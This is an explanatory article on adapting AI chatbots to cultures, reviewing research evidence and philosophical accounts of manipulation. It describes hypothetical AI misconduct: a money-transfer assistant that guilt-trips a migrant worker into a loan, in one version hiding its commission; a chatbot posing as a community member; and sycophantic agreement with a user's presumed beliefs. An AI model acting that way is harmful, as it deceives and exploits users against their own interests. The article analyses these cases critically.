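# Cultural Adaptation of AI: When Tailoring Helps and When It Manipulates

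## What does it mean to adapt an AI system to a culture?

Cultural adaptation of an AI system means changing its language, manner, examples, advice or values to fit a cultural group or a user who seems to belong to one. Localisation is adaptation for a whole country or region, often with the help of its government or under its law. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes one such project, a pilot version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that follows the local curriculum and teaching methods. Adaptation can make an assistant easier to understand and its advice easier to follow. It can also be used to manipulate people, which means influencing them by bypassing or impairing their reasoning.

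Suppose a woman from the Marshall Islands, now living in the United States, has just learned that she has type 2 diabetes and asks a chatbot what to eat. Without adaptation, the chatbot tells her in English to swap white bread for wholegrain, keep pasta to a small portion, fill half her plate with vegetables and check her blood sugar regularly. With adaptation, it replies in Marshallese, refers to rice and breadfruit instead of bread and pasta, and suggests that the whole household change how it cooks and learn to do the blood sugar checks together. The medical core of the answer, meaning its facts, risks and options and the balance between them, stays the same.

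### Where adaptation happens

A chatbot like this runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It writes an answer by making that prediction over and over. What it has learned is stored in billions of numbers called parameters. Developers can adapt a model by changing its parameters, through the training data or fine-tuning. They can also adapt it without changing the parameters, by changing the text it receives before it answers. This text can include a system prompt or what the service has stored or guessed about the user.

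Training data limits what a model can know about a culture. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label 5.6 million samples from ten datasets by whether they touched on culture. About 65% did in web text for the first and largest stage of training, compared with 12% in a popular dataset for teaching models to follow instructions, 18% in one for teaching them which answers to prefer, and under 1% in one for step-by-step reasoning, where nearly nine in ten samples were mathematics. These figures are rough, because the labelling model's agreement with human reviewers about culture was 0.27 for English and 0.61 for Hindi, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model also read whole web documents but only the prompts from the later datasets, which probably widens the gap. Still, Aya, an instruction dataset written by a multilingual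 community of volunteers, reached 68%, so the drop after the first stage depends a good deal on who writes the data.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A developer who wants a model for Japan can fine-tune it on Japanese material, but choosing that material is hard. *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness* (2026) looked for measurable features of Arabic, Chinese and Japanese datasets that would predict how well a model does on cultural tests after fine-tuning, and found no single feature that worked across languages and models. Good data are scarce for smaller languages, so some developers add text generated by other models. *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (2026) argues that such text mostly imitates general cultural knowledge and does not prepare a model for the tasks people bring to it.

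Fine-tuning also shapes models that nobody has set out to adapt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method, people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Gârbacea (2026) points out in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that this loses the preferences of the minority. If 60% of the raters like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, everybody gets direct answers. The raters are mostly English-speaking, Western and educated, and a model asked what a wedding looks like tends to describe a Western one. An "unadapted" answer therefore reflects the culture of the data and the raters.

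The system prompt is a set of instructions that the operator, the organisation running the service, places before every conversation. It may be as simple as an instruction to answer as a person from Iran would. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave eight models a survey that scores countries on cultural dimensions. When the prompt named no country, most of the models scored closest to the United States. When the system prompt named one of six countries, seven of the eight models moved closer to that country. They had trouble with Japan and China, even though two of the models were made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar effect in five models whose parameters anyone can download, and reports that prompts found by software that searches for good wording usually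 worked better than prompts written by hand. Both results concern answers to survey questions, which are quite different from advice to a sick person. Gârbacea thinks prompts are good at steering surface behaviour but less effective at changing the underlying reasoning.

Memory and inference adapt a system to individual users. A chatbot may store what a user told it, or infer things she never mentioned. The Future of Privacy Forum's *“Personality vs. Personalization” in AI Systems* gives the example of a system that adopts an English accent because the user's internet address corresponds to London. A cultural cue is anything from which a system infers a user's culture, such as a language, dialect, name, place, or stated faith. Users supply some cues on purpose and many without noticing.

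### What can change

Health educators classified ways to adapt a message to a culture long before chatbots existed, and their schemes apply fairly well to AI. Kreuter, Lukwago and colleagues (2003), in *Achieving cultural appropriateness in health promotion programs*, distinguished five strategies. Kreuter and McClure (2004), in *The Role of Culture in Health Communication*, explain four of them at length and leave out the constituent-involving strategy because it concerns more than the message.

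- Peripheral strategies package a message in colours, images, typefaces or pictures that a group will recognise as its own. In a chatbot this means the avatar, the colour scheme and the greeting.
- Evidential strategies present evidence that a problem affects the group, such as the statement that Black Americans have higher rates of colorectal cancer than White Americans. A chatbot might give a Marshallese user the diabetes rate among Marshallese adults.
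- Linguistic strategies put the message into the group's main or native language. A chatbot can reply in Marshallese, or in the user's own dialect of English.
- Constituent-involving strategies draw on members of the group, from using their stories to handing them control of the project. For a chatbot, community members might write training examples, correct replies before release, or own the service.
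- Sociocultural strategies set the message within the group's values, beliefs and habits and build on them. A chatbot might plan diabetes care around shared family meals.

One programme can use all five strategies. *The ʻOhana Day Project* describes a cancer-screening day for Native Hawaiians, who helped to plan it. It was a family celebration with Hawaiian music and food. The leaflets showed healthy Hawaiians and used Hawaiian phrases, and a Native Hawaiian physician presented evidence that cancer was a problem for the community. In *A Portfolio Analysis of Culturally Tailored Trials*, Torres-Ruiz, Robinson-Ector and colleagues (2018) found that 91% of the 33 trials they examined used three or more strategies, which makes it hard to tell which strategy is responsible for a trial's results.

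The categories also overlap. *Cultural Tailoring and Targeting of Messages*, a review of 63 studies, argues that one of them, community involvement, is a way of making a message rather than part of its content. This matters for chatbots because a user cannot tell from a reply whether anyone from her community checked it.

Resnicow and colleagues (1999), in *Cultural sensitivity in public health*, divided cultural sensitivity more simply, by depth. Surface structure is the match between a message and a group's observable features, including its people, places, language, music, food and clothing. Deep structure covers the cultural, social, historical, environmental and psychological forces that influence the behaviour in question. On their account, surface structure makes people more willing to receive a message, and deep structure makes it matter to them. The boundary is unclear in practice.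 *Cultural adaptation of health interventions including a nutrition component in Indigenous peoples* counts a direct translation as surface and a translation with culturally relevant statements as deep. *Adapting evidence-informed complex population health interventions for new contexts* reviewed guidance documents and found none that gave a specific method for telling the two apart.

The table sets the things that can change in an AI system, in a rough order from shallow to deep, against both schemes.

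| What changes | In the diabetes conversation | Strategy in Kreuter and colleagues | Level in Resnicow and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language and dialect | A reply in Marshallese | Linguistic | Surface or deep, depending on the translation |
| Manners and examples | A polite local greeting; breadfruit in place of pasta | Mostly peripheral | Surface |
| Evidence about the user's group | Diabetes rates among Marshallese adults | Evidential | Mostly surface |
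| Values and priorities in advice | A plan for the household, not the patient alone | Sociocultural | Deep |
| Persona | A Marshallese name and voice; "we" and "our islands" | Partly peripheral | Surface or deep, depending on how full the character is |
| Facts | A risk goes missing because it is unwelcome | None | None |
| Goal | The advice steers her towards a sponsor's product | None | None |

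The last rows do not fit properly into either scheme because health campaigns had settled their facts and purpose before anyone began to adapt them, and their narrators were normally people. With a language model, an operator can change the facts, the purpose and the narrator in a few lines of a system prompt. Some developers have set their own limits. OpenAI's published position allows localisation to affect language or tone, but not the substance or balance of the facts. Its *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, makes an exception where the law requires a change.

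### A group and a person

All of these adaptations can be made for a group or for an individual. In principle, communication researchers call adapting to a group targeting and adapting to an individual tailoring. Of the studies in *Cultural Tailoring and Targeting of Messages*, 86% were presented as cultural tailoring, but only a quarter were tailoring alone, and another 31% mixed the two. In AI, the corresponding distinction is between adaptation to a group and personalisation, which draws on one user's preferences, history or situation.

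In a trial with 1,227 women at urban public health centres, Kreuter and his colleagues assessed each woman's religiousness, collectivism, racial pride and attitude to time, then sent some of the women a health magazine tailored to their individual results. A woman with little interest in religion was therefore not sent a religious magazine just because of her race. A chatbot that adapts to a user's name or dialect relies on an assumption about the group, without any such assessment of the user.

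A belief about a cultural group is a poor guide to any one person in it. Kreuter and McClure call age, race, sex and place of residence "at best only a crude proxy" for culture. Braithwaite and Resnicow, in *Ethnicity and Health*, use the term "ethnic glossing" for overlooking the variety within a group. Their example is African American teenagers in low-income public housing, who look like a uniform group but differ widely in religiousness, education, political beliefs and their parents' attitudes. They add that messages built on Afrocentric themes may appeal to some African Americans and seem insensitive to others. Language is no better a proxy for culture. Sahu and colleagues found that adding languages to a dataset increased the number of places represented but, after a point, did not increase the share of cultural content.

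Uncertainty grows quickly when a chatbot guesses people's culture from their language and then their wishes from their culture. Suppose nine in ten people who write to it in a certain language come from the culture it associates with that language, and seven in ten people from that culture want their families involved in medical decisions. Then 63% of the writers (0.9 × 0.7) both come from the culture and want this. The chatbot would be wrong about the culture, the wish or both for the other 37%, and it could avoid most of these mistakes by asking.

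### Sycophancy, and why depth does not settle the matter

Personalisation also carries a risk of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear rather than what is accurate. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that reinforcement learning from human feedback can push a system towards pleasing users when it should contradict them. Given a cultural cue, such a system can agree with what people like the user supposedly believe before she has expressed any view.

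A chatbot can respect a belief without agreeing with it. For patients who see an illness as a punishment from God, Braithwaite and Resnicow recommend messages that take account of the belief without necessarily accepting or refuting it. A chatbot following that advice could acknowledge the belief and still explain what the treatment does and what happens without it. A sycophantic chatbot would agree that the illness is a punishment and drop the subject of treatment. Both replies engage with the user's religion, so both count as deep on Resnicow's scale.

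So depth is a poor guide to harm. It is a measure of how far an adaptation reaches into the values and beliefs that motivate people, not of whether they end up with a true picture or a fair chance to weigh the advice. A Marshallese name and the word "we" are very shallow changes, but they could lead the woman with diabetes to think that someone from her own islands is writing to her. That would be deception, which means causing a person to hold a false belief through a false statement or a misleading presentation. Even if every sentence about food were correct, the false belief would matter because, as Kreuter and McClure report, people often like and trust a source more when it seems similar to them.

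A real diabetes programme for Marshallese adults in the United States went much deeper. In the trial that Torres-Ruiz and colleagues describe, community members, researchers and clinicians rewrote a standard diabetes course. They added the idea that God gives people the strength to make healthy choices, and they involved the patient's whole family in tasks such as glucose monitoring. The trial was set up to test whether this version controls diabetes better than the standard one. Either way, the course drew on faith and kinship to help patients do something they had their own reasons to do, and Marshallese people helped decide how.

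## What good does cultural adaptation do?

The Marshallese diabetes trial compares an adapted course with the standard one, so it can show whether the adaptation helps. Comparing an adapted course with no course can only show whether the course as a whole helps. The trial also measures control of diabetes, which the patients wanted. Asking people only whether they liked the course cannot show that it helped them.

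Researchers measure success in three main ways. They can test comprehension by asking a person to explain accurate advice in her own words or apply it to a new case. They can check whether she reached her own goal, such as steadier blood sugar. Or they can record engagement, meaning how much she liked the system, how long she used it and whether she came back.

Only comprehension and progress towards the user's own goals show a benefit. Someone who understands her options is better able to choose among them, whatever she chooses, and someone who reaches her own goal is better off by her own standard. Engagement can rise without improving comprehension or progress. The woman with diabetes might talk to a chatbot every evening because it speaks Marshallese and asks about her family, yet her blood sugar might not improve. Engagement still matters as a means, because people gain little from a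 course they abandon in the second week. But companies often earn money from engagement, and flattery can also increase it.

The goal in a study may be someone else's rather than the participants'. People who join a trial of therapy for anxiety presumably want less anxiety. But when a health department texts smokers to get them to quit, some of them may not want to.

### How unadapted systems answer

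The value of adaptation depends largely on whether an ordinary chatbot gives culturally neutral answers. Gareth Barkin, an anthropologist who has studied Indonesia for more than thirty years, began to doubt that it does after a friend asked ChatGPT, in Indonesian, about a family dispute. The reply was in perfect Indonesian, but it advised the friend to put his own preferences first, speak directly and consider cutting off relatives who ignored his boundaries.

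Barkin then questioned ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in English and Indonesian about education, responsibility, well-being and several Indonesian terms that are hard to translate. He reports in The Jakarta Post that the answers about education in both languages focused on individual development, autonomy, critical thinking and preparation for work. They largely left out the ethical discipline that Indonesian traditions of schooling emphasise.

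His most informative test used the word *malu*. Dictionaries translate it as shame or embarrassment, but anthropologists describe something closer to an awareness of one's place among other people, which a person might feel when speaking out of turn in front of elders. When Barkin asked for a definition, the models' definitions included this social side. But when he used the word in a scenario without asking what it meant, all three models treated it as a private emotion, and one typical answer recommended self-reflection and confidence-building. The models had the relevant knowledge but did not apply it, and adaptation might correct this sort of failure.

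These tests have clear limits. In his newspaper account, Barkin reports results only for education and *malu*, and he doesn't say how many prompts he used or which model versions he tested. According to the University of Puget Sound, where he teaches, he began the research shortly after ChatGPT's release, so some of the answers may come from models that few people still use. The family dispute is an anecdote, not one of the test questions. Barkin judged the answers against other scholars' work and reports no ratings from Indonesian users, some of whom may want career advice when they ask about education.

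He attributes the pattern mainly to training data, noting that about 90% of the text behind Meta's Llama 2 was in English. *Towards culturally-appropriate AI for health in the majority world* cites an analysis of more than 1,800 datasets in which creators from Africa and South America had a share of under 0.2%. Models from elsewhere have their own defaults. According to Barkin, the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen tend to advise silence or indirect phrasing in a workplace disagreement, while Western models recommend direct correction in private.

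Even the language of a question can change health advice. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* describes an experiment in which models received the same information about a friend's depression in English or in Chinese. In English, they rated the depression as more severe and were more likely to recommend a therapist. Earlier research had found a similar difference among human subjects, so the models were, in a sense, culturally accurate in both languages. But if the friend was seriously ill, the Chinese answer served her worse, even though it matched a common attitude. A close match with a culture's attitudes, like engagement, is therefore not a measure of benefit.

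### Can surveys measure cultural bias?

Barkin read a small number of answers closely. Most researchers in this field instead give models surveys designed to compare countries, as Luther and Brown did. An influential example is *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models*, by Tao and colleagues (2024). Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) report in *Randomness, Not Representation* that Tao and colleagues found OpenAI's GPT models consistently leaned towards self-expression values, which put personal freedom ahead of security, but varied a good deal on whether they were secular or traditional. Tao and colleagues also tried naming a country in the prompt, a technique called cultural prompting. It brought the models' answers closer to people's answers for some countries, but for others it failed or made the bias worse.

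Khan and colleagues question whether such surveys measure a stable property of a model. They gave 180 opinion questions to five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral, and varied only the presentation, sometimes reversing the order of the answer options or requiring the model to reply with the text of an option and not just its number. These changes didn't alter the meaning of the questions, but they often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

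They found the same instability when the models rated cover letters for hiring. GPT-4o had rewritten the letters to create pairs that differed in cultural tone, for example individualist and collectivist. Asking a model to give its reasons before the rating significantly changed its preferences on three of the six cultural dimensions.

A third experiment tested an earlier finding that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. The earlier researchers had forced the model to choose between, for example, saving people in one country and saving people in another. Khan and colleagues also got unequal values when they forced a choice, but when they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison among the 11 countries.

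Cultural prompting did poorly in Khan and colleagues' tests. With a prompt from earlier research, the models' answers differed from the human answers, on average, about six times as much as human answers from different countries differed from one another. With software-optimised prompts, they still differed nearly twice as much. Part of this gap may come from comparing a model's single answers with national averages, which tend to lie nearer the middle of a scale. Rather than dismiss surveys of models as worthless, Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers register their methods in advance and deliberately try to break their own results.

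*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) also complicates the idea of a fixed American bias. It compared the values that models gave for many countries with human data on six dimensions. The models' scores for all the countries clustered near the middle of nearly every dimension and differed markedly from the human scores. So a model asked to represent Japan or Brazil may give something close to a global average rather than a Japanese, Brazilian or American profile.

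*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argin and colleagues, 2025) reports a more hopeful result. It found that models often default to English-centred answers even when writing in another language, but that they retain local knowledge, and that adding explicit cultural context to the prompt makes their answers fit the local culture significantly better. This need not conflict with the failures of cultural prompting, which involved reproducing a nation's survey answers. Users mostly need suitable local answers, and providing those is a different task.

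The survey dispute thus weakens claims such as "this model has American values" much more than it weakens the case for adaptation. Barkin's result with *malu* also depended on the form of the question, and the users who received the poorer answer had asked it in the more natural form.

### Adapted psychological treatments

The largest body of evidence on whether adaptation helps comes from psychotherapy. Therapists have long translated treatments, replaced their examples and metaphors, and worked religious or family values into them. In *A Meta-Analysis of Cultural Adaptations of Psychological Interventions*, Hall, Ibaraki and colleagues (2016) aimed to reconcile eleven earlier meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of other studies). Their meta-analysis covered 78 studies with 13,998 participants, 95% of whom were not European American.

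Such reviews usually report an effect size, written *d* or *g*, which is the difference between two groups' average outcomes divided by the standard deviation of the outcomes. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.5 means that the average person in the better group does better than about 69% of the people in the other.

The overall results look good by this measure. *Assessing the efficacy of a culturally adapted cognitive behavioural internet-delivered treatment* cites a pooled effect of 0.67 for adapted interventions, with 0.76 for treatment and only 0.25 for prevention. Soto, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Cultural adaptations and therapist multicultural competence*, found an effect of 0.50 across 99 studies. It fell to 0.35 when they allowed for publication bias, the tendency of disappointing results to stay unpublished. CIC's *Digest No. 12* (2024), a research bulletin for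 colleges, said in its summary of that review that adaptation can "enormously improve" treatments, which overstates a worthwhile effect of 0.35.

The main difficulty in measuring the benefit of adaptation is that studies compare adapted treatments with different things. Suppose that, compared with a waiting list, a standard therapy has an effect of 0.5 and its adapted version has an effect of 0.6. A trial of the adapted version against the waiting list would report 0.6, although the adaptation contributed only 0.1. Reviews often mix such trials with direct comparisons of adapted and unadapted treatments, and later readers lose track of which comparison a result reflects. Griner and Smith's much-cited analysis of 76 studies found an effect of 0.45. *No implementation without cultural adaptation* presents this as an advantage over unadapted treatment, while *Assessing the efficacy of a culturally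 adapted cognitive behavioural internet-delivered treatment* describes it as a comparison with control groups.

A better guide is an analysis of 21 studies that directly compared adapted with unadapted psychotherapy. *No implementation without cultural adaptation* reports its effect size as 0.32, which means the average patient in adapted therapy did better than about 63% of those in unadapted therapy. The benefit is modest, and few studies have tested it directly. Only 13 of the 94 studies in *Neuroscientific Framework of Cognitive–Behavioral Interventions for Mental Health Across Diverse Cultural Populations* compared an adapted version of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured treatment that works on unhelpful thoughts and habits, with the standard one. *Systemic Intervention Through Relational Savoring* says that only a few studies have found adapted CBT more effective than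 standard CBT, and warns that a change can do harm if it weakens the part of a treatment that works.

Some reviews offer indirect evidence that adaptation helps by relating the amount of adaptation to the size of the effect. *No implementation without cultural adaptation* cites an analysis of 65 studies in which the treatments with the most adaptations worked best, and *Community cognitive interviewing to inform local adaptations of an e-mental health intervention* reports a similar pattern for self-help programmes. But these comparisons are between different studies, and a team that adapts a programme thoroughly may also have more money, better-trained staff or closer ties with the community, which could also improve results.

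Newer evidence has not settled the matter. *The Effectiveness and Outcomes of Culturally Adapted Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* (Wakif, Ip and colleagues, 2026) pooled 16 randomised trials with 4,787 people. Adapted CBT reduced anxiety by 0.86, with a confidence interval from 0.07 to 1.66, which includes both a trivial effect and a huge one. For depression the estimate was 0.59 and not statistically significant, and it fell to 0.34 after correcting for studies that might be missing. Quality of life hardly changed. In twelve of the trials the control group received usual care or waited for treatment, so most of the evidence concerns CBT as a whole and reveals little about the adaptation. Results also varied so much between trials that Wakif and colleagues describe their averages as summaries of very different results, not as estimates of a single effect.

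### Apps, websites and text messages

Wakif and colleagues left out apps and self-help programmes, which are closer to a chatbot than a therapist is. Evidence for adapting these digital programmes is weaker. Spanhel and colleagues reviewed 55 studies of them in *Cultural adaptation of internet- and mobile-based interventions for mental disorders*. On average, the programmes had been adapted in 12 of the 17 ways that the reviewers identified. *Challenges in implementing cultural adaptations of digital health interventions* points out that none of the studies compared an adapted programme with its original. In most cases there was no clear evidence of better results or greater engagement. Spanhel and colleagues sensibly assessed these separately, measuring effectiveness by the change in people's symptoms and adherence by the share of modules they completed.

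*Culturally adapting internet- and mobile-based health promotion interventions* (Balci, Spanhel and colleagues, 2022) examined 13 randomised trials with 10,747 participants. The programmes encouraged people to exercise, eat well, drink less, stop smoking or practise safer sex. Compared with control groups that received another programme or service, the adapted programmes had an effect of 0.10 in the short term and 0.20 in the long term. Neither effect was statistically significant. For smoking, the results were compatible with anything from halving the odds of quitting to multiplying them by six.

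Physical activity was the exception, with a long-term effect of 0.48 in three trials with 296 people. Two of those three trials made deep changes, compared with only four of the thirteen overall. This is at best a hint that deep changes help, because the largest of the three made only surface changes.

Balci and colleagues conclude that adaptation might not be worth the effort. Their trials cannot show this, because no control group received the same programme without the adaptation. In the three trials of physical activity, one control group got only an activity tracker, and the other two got text messages or a website about different health topics. The poor results elsewhere might mean that adaptation adds nothing, or that the programmes were weak with or without it. They do show that adapting a digital programme is not enough to make it work well.

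### Workplace e-mails in Japanese

*Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel, 2025) used an experiment with a language model to compare adapted and unadapted versions of the same text. It started from a common problem in offices. A Japanese employee who is asked whether a report will be ready by five o'clock may reply "it is possible" to signal doubt. An American who reads a literal translation may take this as a yes and miss a deadline.

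The researchers studied translation in the other direction, from English to Japanese. American employees of a large technology company wrote five fictional e-mails from a subordinate to a supervisor: a request for more time, a refusal, a disagreement, an apology and a message of thanks. GPT-4.5 translated each e-mail with three different prompts. In the first, the researchers asked only for a translation. In the second, they said that the reader was a Japanese supervisor and asked for suitable language. In the third, they also explained Japanese business etiquette, including forms of address and the avoidance of direct refusals.

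The prompts changed the style considerably. With the plain prompt, the model kept first names and added a polite suffix. It switched to family names when the prompt included information about the reader, and with the full instructions it also used job titles. Apologies and thanks became stronger. The messages' directness hardly changed, although directness is one of the best-known differences between American and Japanese business writing.

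Fifty native Japanese speakers then rated all 15 translations in a preregistered experiment. On a seven-point scale, the average rating for appropriateness rose from 5.52 with the plain prompt to 5.72 with the note about the reader and 5.83 with the full instructions. Both gains over the plain prompt were statistically significant. Willingness to comply with the e-mail rose from 5.41 to 5.55 with the note and 5.64 with the full instructions, but only the gain from the full instructions was significant. The gains were small, partly because the raters already thought well of the plain translations. The note about the reader, a single sentence, produced most of the improvement in appropriateness.

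Whether the adaptation helped depends on whose goals we consider. The sender wants a polite e-mail and a favourable answer, and the adapted translations probably help with both. The supervisor needs to understand what has happened and decide what to do about it. If he is more willing to comply, that does not show that he understands the situation.

In the English original of the request for more time, the writer explains that a dashboard is out of date and that the colleague who owns it has promised to update it within a day. The translation made with the full instructions adds a phrase that means "my failure to check properly". Tenzer and colleagues classify this as self-deprecation, a customary way to soften a request in Japanese. A Japanese supervisor may well read it that way, but may also conclude that the writer caused the delay. The raters never saw the English originals, and the questionnaire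 had no question about who was at fault.

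## When does influence become manipulation?

In the experiment with Japanese e-mails, adapted translations made readers slightly more willing to comply without giving them any new reason to. Rational persuasion, by contrast, gives a person reasons and evidence that she can examine and reject. Coercion leaves her no acceptable alternative, as when an employer threatens to dismiss her. Manipulation differs from both, but so does a lot of ordinary influence that isn't manipulative. A man who wears a good suit to a job interview offers little evidence about how he will work and doesn't threaten anyone, yet it would be odd to accuse him of manipulating the interviewers.

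That example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). Its 2026 revision sorts most definitions of manipulation into three rough groups: influence that bypasses reason, trickery, and pressure. The entry also separates what manipulation is from when and why it is wrong. A company and its critics might agree that a chatbot manipulated someone and still disagree about whether that was justified.

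### A money-transfer assistant in four versions

Suppose Bikash, a Nepali construction worker in Qatar, uses an app to send his parents 1,000 riyals a month. The app's AI assistant treats his language and the destination of his transfers as cultural cues. Shortly before Dashain, a major Hindu festival in Nepal, he opens the app to send the usual amount. The assistant could respond in four ways.

- In version 1, it greets him in Nepali with the customary respectful form of address, then explains the fee and the exchange rate.
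- In version 2, it also reminds him, truthfully, that Dashain begins in nine days and that a transfer takes two working days.
- In version 3, it offers him a loan of 3,000 riyals, which he would repay at 300 riyals a month for a year. When he hesitates, it asks what kind of son leaves the parents who raised him with so little at Dashain. His parents have not asked for more money. The app states clearly that its provider earns a commission on the loan.
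- In version 4, it makes the same offer and the same appeal but conceals the commission.

### Hidden influence

In 2019, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed that "manipulation is hidden influence". On their definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls especially influential, the person is not aware of the influence and could not easily become aware of it. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Roessler and Susser, 2019) adds that online manipulation works by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how people make decisions.

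Version 4 fits this definition well. Bikash assumes that the assistant suggests a loan because it would help his parents, and he can't take into account a commission he doesn't know about. The definition also clearly separates manipulation from coercion, as the philosopher Michael Klenk concedes in *(Online) Manipulation*, although he goes on to reject the definition. People who give in to a threat know what is happening to them, whereas victims of hidden influence find out later or never.

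Klenk rejects the definition because some manipulation is plain to see. In one case he takes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father, Mike, considers dangerous. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. In another case, from Moti Gorin, a recovering alcoholic is competing with a colleague for a promotion. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and praises drunkenness, without hiding his purpose. She relapses and loses the promotion.

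Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum deny that open pressure of this kind is manipulation. They argue that if the victim could have resisted, she made her own decision for a bad reason, and if she could not, she was coerced. Their view is consistent, but it means that version 3 is not manipulation as long as Bikash recognises the appeal to guilt. They could still condemn it on other grounds.

It is also hard to decide how much Bikash has to recognise before the influence no longer counts as hidden. He can see that the assistant is playing on his feelings, but not whether it chose those words because they had worked on thousands of other Nepali customers. Susser and his co-authors answer this sort of worry by appealing to what people ordinarily assume. A smoker who sees a frightening picture on a cigarette packet can guess roughly why it is there, even if he knows no psychology, so the influence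 is not hidden. Whether Bikash could make a similar guess depends on how familiar he is with such systems.

### Faulty beliefs, desires and emotions

In 1996 Robert Noggle argued that beliefs, desires and emotions are subject to norms. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and a person's attention should go to what matters for the choice. He defined manipulative action as "the attempt to get someone's beliefs, desires, or emotions to violate these norms". *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner 2024) calls his account the most significant of the recent efforts to clarify the concept of manipulation.

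Its standard illustration is Iago in Shakespeare's *Othello*, who leads Othello into false beliefs, unwarranted suspicion and irrational emotion. The account also explains what is wrong with version 3 even if the assistant hides nothing. Bikash is sending his parents the usual money and they have asked for nothing else, so the assistant is trying to make him feel much guiltier than he should.

One difficulty is deciding whose norms to apply. In 1996 Noggle used the influencer's own, so a person counted as manipulating only if he aimed to produce a state of mind that he himself considered faulty. But Mike sincerely thinks that Janice ought to feel extremely guilty for worrying her parents. By his own standards he is improving her emotions, so Noggle's early definition would not cover him. An objective standard might, but someone would have to decide how guilty a daughter should feel, and families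 differ greatly about that.

Pressure causes another problem, because a father who buys his daughter a phone after a month of nagging may have no false beliefs or unsuitable emotions. Noggle's more recent "Mistake Account" (2025) treats such cases as akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgement. On this account, manipulation works by inducing a mistake, which can be either a faulty state of mind or an akratic choice. This covers the father if he still thinks he ought to refuse, but not if he calmly decides that some peace is worth the price of a phone.

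### Influence against a person's interests

In the conference draft *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, Barnhill accepts most of Noggle's earlier account of manipulation but finds it too broad. She imagines an adviser who accurately tells a president that tough-looking decisions will get him re-elected. The president starts a war for that reason, and so falls short of several ideals, including compassion. But the adviser has only told him what would serve his interests, which Barnhill does not call manipulation.

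In the published version of her definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barnhill describes manipulation as directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that the person falls short of the ideals for them, in ways that typically don't serve the person's self-interest or probably don't in the situation at hand. The word "typically" leaves room for manipulation that happens to help. For example, Barnhill counts it as manipulation when a nurse flirts with a stubborn patient until he takes his heart medicine, even though the medicine is good for him.

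Barnhill compares a home seller who bakes cookies before a viewing so that the smell will attract buyers with a bakery that puts fresh cookies by an open window for the same purpose. In her view, only the home seller manipulates people, because the smell of cookies is an acceptable motive for buying cookies but a poor one for buying a house. By the same reasoning, festival music is acceptable in an advertisement for sweets, where it appeals to a good reason to buy them, but manipulative in an advertisement for a loan, because it gives no one a reason to accept the interest rate.

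Version 3 easily meets Barnhill's definition if the guilt is excessive, because excessive guilt typically leads people to neglect their own interests, and this loan would cost Bikash 600 riyals. But suppose an assistant flattered his ambition until he stopped supporting his parents and kept the money for himself. If such selfishness typically benefits the person who gives in to it, her definition would not count the flattery as manipulation, because of its clause about self-interest, even though he may care more about his parents than his savings. To cover this case, "interest" would have to include what Bikash wants for other people.

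### Indifference to reasons

Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, defines manipulation as influence that pursues a goal by methods not chosen for the purpose of revealing reasons to the person. He had earlier called such influence "careless," but changed the word to "indifferent" because manipulators often plan with great care and are indifferent only to whether their methods reveal reasons.

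Klenk's example is YouTube's recommendation system, which is designed to keep people watching. If it suggests an extremist video to someone, it does so because the video is likely to hold her attention, whether or not she has a good reason to watch it. As a first idea for applying his definition, Klenk suggests comparing the method someone chose with the one they would have chosen if they had wanted to reveal reasons. An assistant that wanted to show Bikash the reasons for and against a loan would state the total repayment and ask whether his parents needed the money, whereas the assistant in version 3 asks what kind of son he is.

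The definition also covers people who argue well. Klenk discusses another of Gorin's cases, in which a politician gives voters sound arguments only because she expects that to win her the election. Klenk thinks she still acts manipulatively. Yet the voters receive the same arguments that rational persuasion would have given them, and they can check every step, so it seems strange to call them victims of manipulation.

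Version 1 could be manipulative in the same way. Suppose the provider tested ten greetings and kept the one after which customers sent the most money. Even if that greeting was polite and harmless, the provider would not have chosen it to reveal reasons to customers. Klenk himself sees a danger of classifying too many generative AI systems as manipulative. The danger is considerable, because developers commonly train chatbots to give the replies that people prefer, whatever their reasons for preferring them. Indifference to revealing reasons is therefore more useful as a warning sign of manipulation than as proof of it.

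### Where the definitions differ

The table applies the four definitions to Bikash's assistant. Its entries for Noggle and Barnhill assume that the guilt in versions 3 and 4 is excessive and that the provider knows this.

| Definition | 1: Greeting and fees | 2: Festival reminder | 3: Guilt, commission stated | 4: Guilt, commission concealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum) | No | Probably not | Not if he recognises the pressure | Yes |
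| Faulty state of mind (Noggle) | No | No, because it is true and relevant | Yes | Yes |
| Falling short of ideals, against his interest (Barnhill) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Indifference to reasons (Klenk) | Only if the provider chose the greeting just for its effect | Only if the provider chose the reminder just for its effect | Yes | Yes |

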